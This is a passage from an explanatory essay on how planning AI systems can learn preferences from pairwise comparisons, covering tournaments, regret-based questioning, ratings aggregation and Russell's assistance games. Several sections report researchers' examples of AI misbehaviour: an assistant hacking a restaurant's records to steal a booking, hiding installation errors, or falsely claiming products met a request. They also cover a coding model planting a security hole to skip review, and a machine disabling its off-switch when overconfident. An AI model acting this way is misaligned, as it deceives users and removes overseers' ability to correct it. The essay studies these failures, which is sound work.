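The system needs to ask more questions when the person's answers are inconsistent. Suppose one of the eight plans is the best and the person picks the better plan in any pair 90% of the time. The best plan then survives all three rounds with a probability of 0.9³, or about 73%. Asking about each pair three times and taking the majority answer raises that to about 92%, but requires up to 21 questions.

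Circles cause a different problem by making the winner of a knockout depend on the draw. If the cheap flight meets the roomy one in the first round and the fast flight meets the red-eye, the fast flight wins the tournament. If the cheap flight meets the fast one first, the roomy flight wins. Comparing every pair would reveal the circle, but that takes 28 comparisons for eight plans.

A Swiss-style tournament, as used in chess, is a compromise. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses one to rank strategies for debates between language models. No strategy is eliminated after a loss. In each round, every strategy faces the closest-ranked opponent it hasn't met yet, and the number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of the number of strategies, rounded up. For eight plans, that means three rounds of four matches, or 12 comparisons.

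### Asking only what could change the decision

A system can ask even fewer questions if it already knows roughly what the person likes. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) describes a system that keeps an upper and a lower limit on each reward. Using a rule called *minimax regret*, it calculates the largest regret those limits allow for each policy and provisionally chooses the policy for which this figure is smallest.

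Suppose an assistant is booking one of three hotels for the traveller, on a scale where 0 is the worst hotel in town and 10 is the best:

| Hotel | Possible reward | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 5 to 9 | 2 |
| Business | 6 to 7 | 3 |
| Hostel | 0 to 4 | 9 |

The harbour hotel is the provisional choice because its regret is at most 2, which occurs if it is worth 5 and the business hotel is worth 7. The assistant then asks whether the harbour hotel is worth at least 7. If she says yes, neither of the other options can be better, so the assistant can stop asking. If she says no, the business hotel becomes the safer choice, with a regret of at most 1. The hostel's reward is as uncertain as the harbour hotel's, but the assistant never asks about it because the answer couldn't affect the booking.

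Few people could say whether a hotel is worth 7 out of 10. Regan and Boutilier note that the assistant can instead ask the user to compare the hotel with a gamble that has a 70% chance of the best hotel and a 30% chance of the worst. Amin and Singh used the same kind of question for rooms.

In problems with many steps, the system focuses on rewards that are uncertain and likely to come up often, either under its provisional policy or under the rival policy that could outperform it by the most. Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 randomly generated problems with 50 unknown rewards each. On average, the system found a policy it could prove was best after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50.

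The system found a good policy even though 68% of its original uncertainty about the simulated users' rewards remained at the end. A version that always asked about the most uncertain reward reduced the uncertainty to 16% of its original level but took longer to find a good policy. In a larger problem, dividing computing resources between two servers, regret fell almost to zero after the system had asked 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the 900 rewards.

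The simulated users always answered correctly, and Regan and Boutilier left mistaken answers to future work. The calculations also became slow as the problems grew, although a faster approximation worked well. Still, calculating the largest regret it could cause lets a system determine when it can stop asking questions, which a knockout tournament doesn't let it do.

Newer methods tend to choose the question expected to reveal the most about the person's reward function. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies this to robots. Its system generates several different preferences that would fit the person's answers so far and plans the best movement for each. It then shows the person the two movements between which their choice would be most informative. It also simulates new surroundings in which the preferences would lead to more distinct movements, for example by rearranging the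 objects on a table. This serves the same purpose as Amin and Singh's changes to the walls of their mazes, and it takes little effort because nobody has to move real objects.

Tung and colleagues tested the system with 25 people, who each answered six questions per task. In one task, a robot arm had to carry coffee across a table without passing over electronics. The rewards the system learned had a median correlation of 0.97 with the correct ones, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods, though the difference between 0.97 and 0.75 wasn't statistically significant. In a delivery task, the figures were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. Participants also found the system's questions easier to answer. These results are impressive for six answers, which carry at most six bits of information, but they were possible partly because the researchers had already chosen the handful of features that could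 matter. The researchers also told participants which preferences to express, so the study doesn't show how well the method would recover people's own preferences.

### Tournaments of ideas

Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that proposes scientific hypotheses, already selects ideas by comparing them in pairs. A scientist describes a research goal, and some agents search the literature and generate hypotheses. According to Google's *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems*, one agent then acts as a peer reviewer, and another runs an "idea tournament" among the ideas that pass. Further agents refine and combine the best ones, and the new versions enter the tournament too. The other agents receive feedback based on patterns in the wins and losses.

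The tournament uses Elo ratings (Google DeepMind, 2026), the system that chess federations use. After each match, the winner gains points and the loser loses some, with larger changes when the result is a surprise. Each hypothesis ends up with a single number, so the ratings, like a reward function, can't represent circular preferences. Co-Scientist therefore compares plans in pairs, as Christiano suggested, but doesn't look for the equilibrium of his game.

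It also differs from his proposal in that language models compare the hypotheses, partly by simulating a scientific debate between them, while the scientist sets the goal and reads the results. This is probably because judging would take an expert too long. A Swiss-style tournament of 100 hypotheses would take 350 comparisons, and an expert who spent five minutes on each would need 29 hours for a single round of ideas. Torres (2026), in *No. 023* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*, reports that a version Google announced in August 2026 can also run whole cycles of research, including operating laboratory equipment.

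In *Ideation Arena* (2026), human experts compare pairs of research ideas written by AI systems. GPT-5.1, two Claude 4.5 models and an agent built on DeepSeek V3.2 did much better than the other systems. The experts' choices seemed to depend more on whether a system's proposals were specific and had a sound method than on how many steps it had taken to produce them. Ideation Arena uses these judgements to rank a fixed list of AI systems, whereas Co-Scientist needs new judgements for every batch of hypotheses it generates.

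## What comparisons leave to be predicted

Co-Scientist uses language models to compare hypotheses in pairs because no expert has time to make all the comparisons. A travel planner would have the same problem. Twenty flights, thirty hotels and ten sets of excursions make 6,000 possible holidays. Finding the best one in a knockout tournament would take 5,999 comparisons, or nearly 17 hours at ten seconds each. Comparisons are easier to collect from people than scores, but a trained model still has to make most of them on the traveller's behalf by predicting what she would choose.

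### More plans than a person can compare

This kind of prediction is easier than predicting preferences in general. The model doesn't need to predict whether the traveller would prefer the 4,000th-best holiday to the 5,000th. It only has to put some very good ones on a shortlist of, say, five, which she can then compare herself. Her choice also corrects some of the model's mistakes, because she can reject a bad holiday it overrated if she can see what is wrong with it. But she never sees a good holiday that the model underrated and left off the list, so that mistake goes unnoticed.

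Concentrating on the leading options also requires less data. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), people compare an option the system currently favours with a randomly chosen rival. With m options, the number of comparisons needed for the paper's guarantee grows in proportion to m − 1, compared with m(m − 1)/2 when both options are random. For 100 options, that means 50 times fewer comparisons.

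Comparisons of the wrong pairs can leave a model least accurate where accuracy matters most. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang constructed a case like the following, in which travellers value three flights on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Direct | One stop | Overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of travellers | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3% of travellers | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose travellers choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 5, and nearly all the comparisons involve the direct flight. The overnight flight beats it 3.6% of the time and the one-stop flight 3.2% of the time, so a reward model gives the overnight flight a higher score than the one-stop flight. This does no harm until the direct flight sells out and the system books people on the overnight flight, even though the one-stop flight is worth more than six times as much to the average traveller. If people had compared those two flights with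 each other, they would have chosen the one-stop flight 71% of the time.

A model only needs to be right about the options in contention, but developers have to know which options those will be and collect comparisons of them. That is feasible for a system that chooses flights, but much harder for one that invents its own plans.

### When outcomes are uncertain

Suppose the traveller prefers dinner at the best restaurant in town to dinner at a bistro, and the bistro to a sandwich at the station. Her assistant can book the bistro or put her on the restaurant's waiting list, which gives her an even chance of a table and otherwise leaves her with the sandwich. If the restaurant is worth 1 to her and the sandwich 0, the waiting list is worth 0.5. The assistant should book the bistro if it is worth 0.9 to her, but not if it is worth 0.1. She ranks the three meals the same way in both cases, so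 the assistant can't tell from comparisons between the meals whether to book the bistro.

Her ranking is *ordinal* information about which option is better, but the assistant also needs to know by how much, which is *cardinal* information. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that comparisons between gambles can provide this. Here the assistant needs to ask only whether she would rather have the bistro or the waiting list, which she can answer without putting a number on anything.

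People's answers about gambles are predictable enough to be useful, but they depend on the form of the question. Ellis and Huang's language model could predict most choices between lotteries from earlier ones. Most of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students, however, chose the safer bet and then put a higher price on the long shot. A system that learned from both the choices and the prices would get contradictory rewards.

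People may also misjudge probabilities. Someone who treats an even chance as if it were 40% will choose the bistro even if it is worth only 0.45 to her, and the assistant will conclude that it is worth more than 0.5. That figure could mislead the assistant about other gambles, so asking about the gamble the person actually faces is safest.

Christiano thinks a system can usually ignore how strong a preference is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that this information is essential. They prove that no training method using only ordinal comparisons of answers can always find the model people prefer. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error in one answer, while model B improves the style of two others. B wins two of the three comparisons, but if the correction is worth 100 and each style improvement is worth 0.2, A is much better overall.

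How often people choose one answer over another doesn't show how much the difference matters to them. Almost everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry formula would treat the two improvements as equally important.

Whitfill and Slocum gave five people more than 25,000 pairs of answers and asked how much they would pay to replace the worse answer in each pair with the better one. This took only about 6–10% longer than asking which was better. In a small test, people also said which of two models they preferred overall, when the models' answers differed on three prompts. Training on the amounts people said they would pay favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on comparisons alone.

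The benefit was less clear in ordinary chatbot training. On new prompts, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often. The method that used payments did better when the researchers gave more weight to important cases (56.7% against 52.8%) and worse on questions of style (55.6% against 66.7%). The payments were hypothetical, and Lichtenstein and Slovic's students contradicted their own choices when asked to name prices.

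Whitfill and Slocum disagree with Christiano less than they seem to. Christiano has people compare the plans the system will choose between. Whitfill and Slocum have people compare single answers, but the system then chooses between models that each give thousands of answers, so it has to weigh one comparison against another. To find out which model was better, they asked people to compare the models, much as Christiano would. But they note that comparing two full chatbots this way might take someone weeks.

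Even unlimited comparisons from a single, perfectly consistent judge may not be enough. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a system that has to use the same strategy in cases it can't tell apart. A simplified version of their example might involve a travel planner that doesn't know on which day a train will be late:

| Schedule | Monday, no delays | Tuesday, no delays | Wednesday, late train | Total |
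|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| With spare time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

If the traveller compares the schedules at the end of each day, the tight one wins two days out of three, but the one with spare time is better overall. Zhao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the ratio of the best achievable result to the actual one grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. They think the same effect makes language models less likely to check their work and backtrack, because these habits look wasteful whenever they turn out to be unnecessary.

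The traveller could avoid this mistake by comparing the schedules before she leaves, knowing that trains are sometimes late. She would then be comparing gambles again and would need a reasonable idea of how often trains are late.

### What the judge can't see

*Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) gives an example of a user who asks an AI system to book a table at a restaurant that turns out to be full. The system hacks into the restaurant's records and replaces someone else's reservation with the user's. The user sees a confirmed booking and gives it a thumbs up, but would have objected if the hacking had been visible.

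When people compare two results, they compare what the system shows them. Most would choose "you have a table at eight" over "sorry, the restaurant is full", so a system that learns from their choices learns to produce results that look good, whether or not they are.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In its model, a judge sees only part of what happens and compares what she believes happened. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide any error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1, a failure with a visible error is worth 0, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −1 because it is harder to fix. When the judge sees no errors, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the installation worked. She values a record with no errors at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so she prefers it to one with an error. The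 assistant learns to hide every error, but she still believes it rarely hides them.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the system seems to do better than it does. They call it *overjustification* when a system gives up something of value to make a good impression, for instance by filling its records with unnecessary detail. They prove that if training on appearances leads to worse behaviour than training on the facts would have, at least one of these problems must be present. The proof assumes that what the judge sees depends only on what happened, not on chance.

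Developers could try to allow for what the judge can't see. If they know exactly what she believes in each case, they can sometimes work out her true preferences from her answers. In other cases, even unlimited answers leave her preferences ambiguous enough to allow arbitrarily high regret. Developers who take this approach also have to predict her beliefs instead of her preferences.

Another option is to give the judge an AI assistant, but so far this has helped only in places. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Some people worked alone. Others saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, or worked through smaller questions for which Google's Gemini often suggested answers. For each question, the researchers took the most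 common answer from three people:

| Type of help | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong | Questions the AI got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people caught far fewer of the AI's mistakes, which is a serious drawback if they are there to catch them. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with smaller questions. Help worked very well on some tasks, such as questions about bias and fairness, where both kinds of help improved accuracy by more than 30 points.

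The people who had help may have differed in other ways from those who worked alone, so the AI's help may not explain the whole difference. The assistants also couldn't search the web, which probably made them less useful on factual questions. Still, choosing perfectly between Sonnet and people working alone would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%, because the people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions. None of the automatic methods the researchers tried came close to this on average.

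Feedback on advice is sometimes more useful when people give it after seeing the results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses, mostly with a language model playing the customer. When the customer rated the advice straight away, training raised satisfaction but made the advice worse. One chatbot claimed that two products met a customer's request for 8K resolution, although neither did. When the customer saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase before rating the advice, both satisfaction and the real value of the advice increased. A study with human participants also favoured this method.

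The simulation is itself a prediction, but of consequences rather than preferences, and the chatbot can't improve its rating by making false promises. This would help with the restaurant booking only if the simulation showed the other guest arriving to find her table gone. If it ended with the user enjoying dinner, the booking would still look like a success.

### What an answer means

Suppose the judge can see everything. The system still has to work out what her choice says about her preferences. Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents often ask people to compare short clips of behaviour, and usually assume that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They calculate the regret of a clip, which for predictable outcomes is

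value of the starting position − (rewards during the clip + value of the final position)

The value of a position is the total reward that the best policy would collect from there.

Imagine a delivery van that loses 1 for every move and gains 50 on arrival. It starts ten moves from its destination, so the starting position is worth 40. In one clip, it makes two moves towards the destination, and in another, two moves away. The rewards total −2 in both clips, so a model based on summed rewards predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. But the van ends at a position worth 42 in the first clip and 38 in the second. The first clip therefore has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, and a model based on regret predicts that people will choose the first about 98% of the time.

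Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 comparisons by 50 people, who had learned the rewards beforehand. The regret model gave a typical probability of 57% to the choices people made, compared with 54% for summed rewards and 50% for guessing. Neither model predicted people very well, and the difference between them was small, but it mattered when the researchers trained on small sets of comparisons. There, the regret model led to nearly optimal driving more often. Both models did well on large sets.

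A wrong interpretation can also do more damage than these figures suggest. If the clips are equally long, adding the same amount to the reward for every move doesn't change which clip has the larger sum. A system that assumes people compare sums therefore can't distinguish a reward of −1 per move from a reward of +1. The van should get to its destination quickly if the reward is −1, but drive around forever if it is +1.

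Changing how people give answers can make the answers easier to interpret. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people to compare clips either by summed rewards or by regret. Their answers then fitted the model they had been taught better in the same game. In a new game, training in summed rewards still had an effect, but training in regret didn't, perhaps because it left people tired. Changing only the wording of the question also helped in some cases. The participants had learned which rewards to pursue, so the training couldn't change what they wanted. Someone facing an unfamiliar decision might be more easily influenced.

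A simpler solution for a planning system is to show people complete plans. If two plans start from the same situation, run to the end and have predictable outcomes, the summed-reward and regret models make the same prediction. When outcomes depend on chance, it still matters whether people are judging the outcome or the decision. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes summed reward as a model of preferences about outcomes, while regret can also represent preferences about decisions. For example, someone who sees that a lottery ticket has won might approve of the prize or disapprove of the purchase, and asking before the draw avoids this confusion.

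### Who chooses the options

The traveller in the previous section preferred the cheap flight to the roomy one, the roomy one to the fast one, and the fast one to the cheap one. A booking site that shows her only two of these flights can get her to choose any of the three. To sell the fast flight, for instance, the site only has to show it next to the cheap one. The site is in effect choosing for her, even though she answers honestly every time.

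She also can't choose an option that nobody shows her. Suppose 1% of the possible holidays are excellent. If the system generates ten at random, the chance that at least one is excellent is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. The chance rises to 63% with 100 holidays and 95% with 300. She can't compare 300 holidays carefully, so the system has to generate better options or narrow down the list, and both require some idea of what she likes. Mistakes at this stage are less dangerous than mistakes in the final choice, because she can still turn down a bad suggestion. But if the system never suggests camping, it may never get evidence that she would have loved it.

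Including the right option may not be enough either. In some of Shi and colleagues' tests, the correct answer was among Sonnet's three candidates but wasn't the one it ranked highest. In those cases, people who picked one of the three chose the correct answer only 11% of the time on questions about deceptive AI behaviour and 16% on questions about values. They couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, and the answers were in random order, so they weren't just choosing the first on the list. The same features that made a wrong answer convincing to people may have led Sonnet to rank it highest.

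A system can also get approval by changing what the person wants. In another version of Dragan's example, the system persuades the user to eat somewhere else instead of admitting that the restaurant is full. The user ends up with a booking and gives the system a thumbs up.

Christiano suggested in earlier work that a critic could review each proposed action and make a counterproposal. If the critic were rewarded whenever the traveller preferred its suggestion, it would have a reason to show her the roomy flight that the booking site left out. This should work well for flights, which anyone can look up. It would work less well if the planner and the critic had learned from the same data and overlooked the same ideas.

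### Whose comparisons?

One person can't supply enough comparisons to train a model from scratch, so developers combine answers from many people, which can hide what each person wants. Suppose, for example, that a canteen serves a lentil curry and several meat dishes. Vegetarians make up 31.6% of its customers, and they value the curry at 1 and every meat dish at 0. The other customers value each meat dish at 0.1 and the curry at 0, perhaps because they don't much like the canteen and often bring their own lunch.

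If everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 10, vegetarians nearly always choose the curry over a meat dish, and the others choose the meat dish 73% of the time. The curry therefore wins half of its comparisons. The meat dishes also win half of their comparisons with one another, so the results show no difference between the dishes. But the curry is worth 0.316 to the average customer and each meat dish only 0.068. If the canteen can serve only one dish, picking a meat dish gives up almost four fifths of the possible benefit.

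Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang use this kind of example to prove that some loss is unavoidable when each person makes only one comparison. They define *distortion* as the best possible average utility divided by the average achieved. Here it is about 4.6 if the canteen picks a meat dish. Nash learning guarantees the lowest distortion that any method can, but it can't recover information missing from the comparisons.

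If each customer makes several comparisons, the canteen might notice that some people always choose the curry, but only if it records who gave which answers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang show that the usual methods, including Nash learning, can't guarantee lower distortion even when people answer more than once.

It is often easier to find out which groups people belong to and give each group a different option. Brodkey and colleagues developed a method that uses groups specified in advance, which may overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. For the group that did worst, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without groups. This means that group got about 93% of the benefit of its best single choice, up from 78%. The method works best when members of a group like similar things. If group membership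 is unrelated to people's preferences, the worst case is no better than without groups.

An assistant with only one user can avoid pooling her preferences with other people's in the final choice by asking her directly. But it still relies on other people's answers to decide what to put on her shortlist. If her tastes are unusual, she is most likely to lose out at this stage.

### When comparisons are enough

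Choosing between three refundable hotel rooms is close to the ideal case for comparison. The options fit on one screen, the photographs and prices show most of what matters, and the person choosing is the one who will sleep there. The assistant still has to predict which rooms to show her, but if it guesses badly, she can ask for three more.

It also helps if the assistant explains how it would carry out each option. "A table at eight" and "a table at eight, by cancelling another guest's booking" are different options, and most people would readily choose a table at nine over the second. This relies on the assistant reporting its methods honestly, which training on comparisons doesn't guarantee.

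It is hard to plan five years of care for an elderly parent by comparing the options. There are thousands of possible arrangements, many of their effects will take years to appear, and by then the parent may be unable to say which she prefers. Comparisons can still help the family choose an arrangement for the next month. If that arrangement is easy to reverse, they can see how she gets on and then compare it with the alternatives again.

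## What researchers conclude about feasibility

A planning system that lets people compare its plans still has to predict which plans belong on the shortlist. Researchers disagree about how reliable such predictions can become. Some doubt that people have definite preferences about most future situations. Others doubt that a system could learn those preferences from people's behaviour and ratings. Still others would rather have AI systems follow agreed standards. These views come from individuals and small teams, so they don't show what most researchers think. The earliest dates from 2018, when no chatbot could provide much information about what people want, and the latest from November 2026.

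### Is there a preference to predict?

In *Is AI Alignment Possible?* (2018), the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that no technology could produce a machine that does exactly what even one person would want. His main argument is that a brain can't hold enough information to describe everyone on Earth precisely, so nobody can have precise preferences about all of their situations. He argues that the problem is worse for the distant future. Our ancestors of ten million years ago had no preferences about colonising space, and Vinding thinks our preferences are about as little help with states of consciousness we can't yet conceive of. He also asks how confidently anyone could predict from your brain today what you will want for dinner in twenty years, if the dishes contain ingredients that haven't been invented yet.

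Vinding thinks that working out what a person would think with more information doesn't solve this, because a little information can reverse a judgement. He used to be a classical utilitarian, weighing happiness against suffering, but a modest number of new arguments turned him into a negative utilitarian, who gives priority to reducing suffering. He thinks calling the outcome of such changes an "idealised" version of someone's earlier preferences is like calling human DNA an idealised version of our ancestors' DNA.

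The argument from information is inconclusive, because a short rule can rank an endless number of options. Someone who would rather pay less for the same airline seat has a preference between any two fares for it, and that rule takes little information to store. People are more likely to lack a preference when the things they care about conflict, as they did for the woman with two job offers. A planning system also usually needs to know only which of a few plans someone would prefer, not her ideal state of the world, and rough preferences often settle that. Vinding allows for this, since he thinks people can still give machines rough rules that seem best on current knowledge, and calls only the hope of precise control a pipe dream.

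Others hold that there is a fact about what a person wants overall, even if it is hard to find. Otherwise, they argue, there would be no fact about whether an AI system was serving her well. But a pantry system that buys too many chips serves its owner badly as long as she has a definite preference about chips, even if she doesn't have one about everything else. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't settle the question, because it limits what an observer can infer from behaviour and leaves open what the person values.

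If a person has no definite preference, an AI system doesn't solve the problem by picking one possible reading of what they want. A speaker in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue about AI safety, imagines that Alice wants a "flurgle" but isn't sure whether that means a chair, a petunia, a volcano or a blue whale. If Bob hands her a petunia, he may or may not have given her what she wants.

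Vinding also argues that people disagree too much for a single goal to suit everyone. Some philosophers think the ideal number of people and other sentient beings in the future is zero, while others think it is enormous. This disagreement matters little for an assistant that books flights for one person, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build a system that acts for humanity as a whole.

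### Can a system learn it from people?

Armstrong concludes that a system can learn preferences from behaviour only if people also supply normative assumptions. Facts from outside behaviour, such as the fact that natural selection shaped people, don't remove this need. Evolution suggests that people probably want food, safety and company, but to know what evolved creatures generally want, someone must already have interpreted the behaviour of some of them.

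Errors by human raters pose a further difficulty. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that these errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable" (quoted in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*), so the best predictor of the ratings will also predict the errors.

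Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers, choosing the better answer in 95 and falling for a persuasive mistake in the other five. A reward model that always preferred the better answer would match 95% of their choices. One that had also learned their weakness for persuasive mistakes would match all of them, so training would favour it, and more ratings would only increase its advantage. Random errors would not have this effect, because no model could learn to predict them.

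In an October 2024 talk, Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, described a study by researchers from Berkeley, Anthropic and elsewhere that used tasks with known rewards. Training on human feedback raised people's ratings of the system while its actual performance got worse, apparently because its work became harder to evaluate.

One speaker in the dialogue accepts that a reward model will be wrong in some places and that people will lose something there, but doesn't see why a model that is "a little off" should lead to catastrophe. The other replies that a model is harmless if it is only slightly inaccurate everywhere. This speaker sees the danger in situations where people's ratings are far from what they want, because a powerful system can bring those situations about.

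The second speaker's everyday, low-stakes examples show that ratings can be poor evidence of people's preferences. A theme park visitor might spend 95% of the day queuing, but the queues may make up only 30% of what she remembers. A system that maximised her rating of the day afterwards could leave her bored for most of it. The first speaker once tried to read as many pages a day as possible and ended up reading lighter books. Page count was a poor measure from the start, so it failed even in an ordinary situation.

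Yudkowsky's argument shows the direction in which training on ratings will err, but not the size of the error. Experiments on overoptimisation support him on the direction, but they also show true scores improving for some time before they fall, so a system that optimises ratings gently may still do people more good than harm. His conclusion holds only if the system optimises very hard and there are situations in which the ratings are disastrously wrong.

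### Do language models already know?

Language models have changed this debate because they learn about people from far more than ratings. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 post, the researcher Matthew Barnett asked whether Yudkowsky and others at MIRI should now expect alignment to be easier than they had thought. GPT-4 followed directions and kept within moral limits fairly well, and it could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. Barnett argued that MIRI had considered it difficult to specify human values in a form a machine could use, and that GPT-4 seemed to provide much of such a specification. He didn't claim that MIRI had expected advanced AI to be ignorant of those values.

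One reply is that knowing what people value is different from caring about it. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might merely predict human morality, but finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises as a person's would. He adds that this doesn't immediately imply that systems smarter than humans will be easy to align. *Alignment is proven tractable* similarly argues that older arguments often assumed nobody could convey their values to a computer at all, and that language models have made this problem tractable without solving it.

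Critics also replied that Barnett's examples were too easy. Almost everyone knows, for example, that somebody should call an ambulance if a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. The critics said the hard part is to specify values that would still be good after a very capable system had optimised for them. Fluri and colleagues' results on rare outputs support this reply, since a reward model can score nearly every output correctly and still score a terrible one highly.

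Part of the disagreement is over what "human values" means. Barnett roughly means what people say when asked, while MIRI's researchers mean what people would conclude after a great deal of idealised reflection. GPT-4's answers are good evidence about what people say, but much weaker evidence about what they would conclude after such reflection, because there is no record of those conclusions to check the answers against.

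Some researchers have tried to prove limits on how much a system could learn. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* summarises two papers for the January 2026 meeting of AAAI, an AI conference. According to the first, aligning a system to "all human values" is intractable even in the best case. Part of the reasoning is that a system needs information to single out one of M possibilities. In the simplest case, it needs log₂ M bits, or about 40 bits for a trillion possibilities. Training on text first doesn't remove this requirement, since the text then has to supply the bits. An objector replied that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier to get than others. This limited objection seems fair, because needing information is a barrier only when the information is scarce. An assistant with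 one user also needs to know much less than all human values.

Dragan agrees with Barnett that models contain a lot of knowledge about what people want, but she worries that developers have no good way to make this knowledge the goal of training. Around 2015, she feared that a robot told to clean up a room would destroy a carefully built house of cards because it lacked the common sense to leave the cards alone. By 2024, she could describe the scene to Gemini, Google's language model, and it could infer that the person probably cared about the house of cards. But developers still train models on rewards learned from human feedback, and those rewards can differ from the model's knowledge of what people want.

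She gives a hypothetical example of a model that writes software. Its developers reward it whenever its code goes into use, and reviewers miss subtle faults, so it learns to get code into use. Later, its users give it more freedom to run experiments, and the best way to get a lot of code into use is to plant a security hole that lets it skip review. If the model knew that people would object, it would have a reason to hide what it was doing. A model that believed people wanted this would do it openly, and people could correct it. On this view, making a model better at predicting what people want could make its misbehaviour harder to detect.

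Dragan finds the idea of asking a model what people want and training it on the answer really promising, but the model's answers can depend on the wording. She described asking a model whether, if it were very hard to improve people's lives, it would instead make them believe they were happy. The model answered no when it had to answer yes or no and then explain, but yes when it only had to answer yes or no. Anyone using such an answer as a training target would first need to check it under many different wordings.

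The evidence that models can predict preferences also comes mostly from preferences people share. For example, almost nobody wants a robot to knock down their house of cards. When Peng and colleagues gave their digital twins 500 of a person's own answers, the twins' predictions became only slightly more accurate. A model can therefore be good at predicting what anyone would object to and much worse at predicting which of two acceptable plans a particular person would choose. For a planning system, this is better than the reverse, because the person can choose between acceptable plans herself.

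### Keeping the machine uncertain

A system that will always be somewhat wrong about what people want could at least allow for that, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. According to *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the book, his three principles are that the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, that it is uncertain at first what they are, and that human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

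Russell and his colleagues turned this into what they now call an *assistance game*. A person and a machine play on the same side, and both score points according to the person's preferences, but the machine isn't told what those are. It learns them while it helps, for example by noticing whether the person prefers a window or an aisle seat. It can also ask questions without being specifically programmed to, because the answers can raise the score.

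Asking also costs the person time and attention. If her answer is always right, the machine should ask whenever

chance that its guess is wrong × loss if it is wrong > cost of asking

Suppose that each interruption costs the traveller about 50 cents' worth of attention. In Park and colleagues' study, Claude got about 27% of people's survey answers wrong even when it had both their interviews and their other answers, so that is a reasonable error rate for an assistant that knows its user well:

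| Decision | Chance the guess is wrong | Loss if it is wrong | Expected loss from guessing | Should it ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand of milk | 27% | $1 | $0.27 | No |
| Hotel room | 27% | $40 | $10.80 | Yes |
| Nonrefundable flight | 1% | $400 | $4.00 | Yes |

How accurate an assistant must be depends on the stakes. It should buy the milk without asking even if it is wrong about milk more than a quarter of the time, but it should check about the flight even if it is 99% sure. An assistant that can ask also needs much less accuracy than one that can't. The rule works only if the assistant knows roughly how often it is wrong. If it put its error rate for hotels at 1% when the true rate was 27%, it would calculate an expected loss of 40 cents and wouldn't ask.

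By the same reasoning, the machine should let people switch it off, because this can produce better results by its own standards. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the traveller and a 30% chance of being worth −20. If it goes ahead without letting her stop it, the expected value is 7 − 6 = 1. If she can stop the plan and always knows whether it is good, she prevents the bad outcome, and the expected value rises to 7.

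People make mistakes, and the machine may conclude that it makes fewer. Suppose the traveller makes the wrong decision about a plan 10% of the time, and the machine is now 99% sure that its plan is good. Going ahead regardless has an expected value of 9.7, while leaving the decision to her has an expected value of only about 8.9, so the machine would choose to disable the switch. This is fine if its confidence is justified. But if its model of her behaviour is wrong, it may be very confident and mistaken, and it will then treat her attempts to correct it as mistakes on her part.

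In an assistance game, the machine thus defers to the person only as long as it estimates that the person knows better. Russell hopes for a mathematical proof that such a machine is very likely to do what people want. Any such proof would have to assume something about how people's behaviour reflects their preferences, and behaviour alone can't confirm that assumption.

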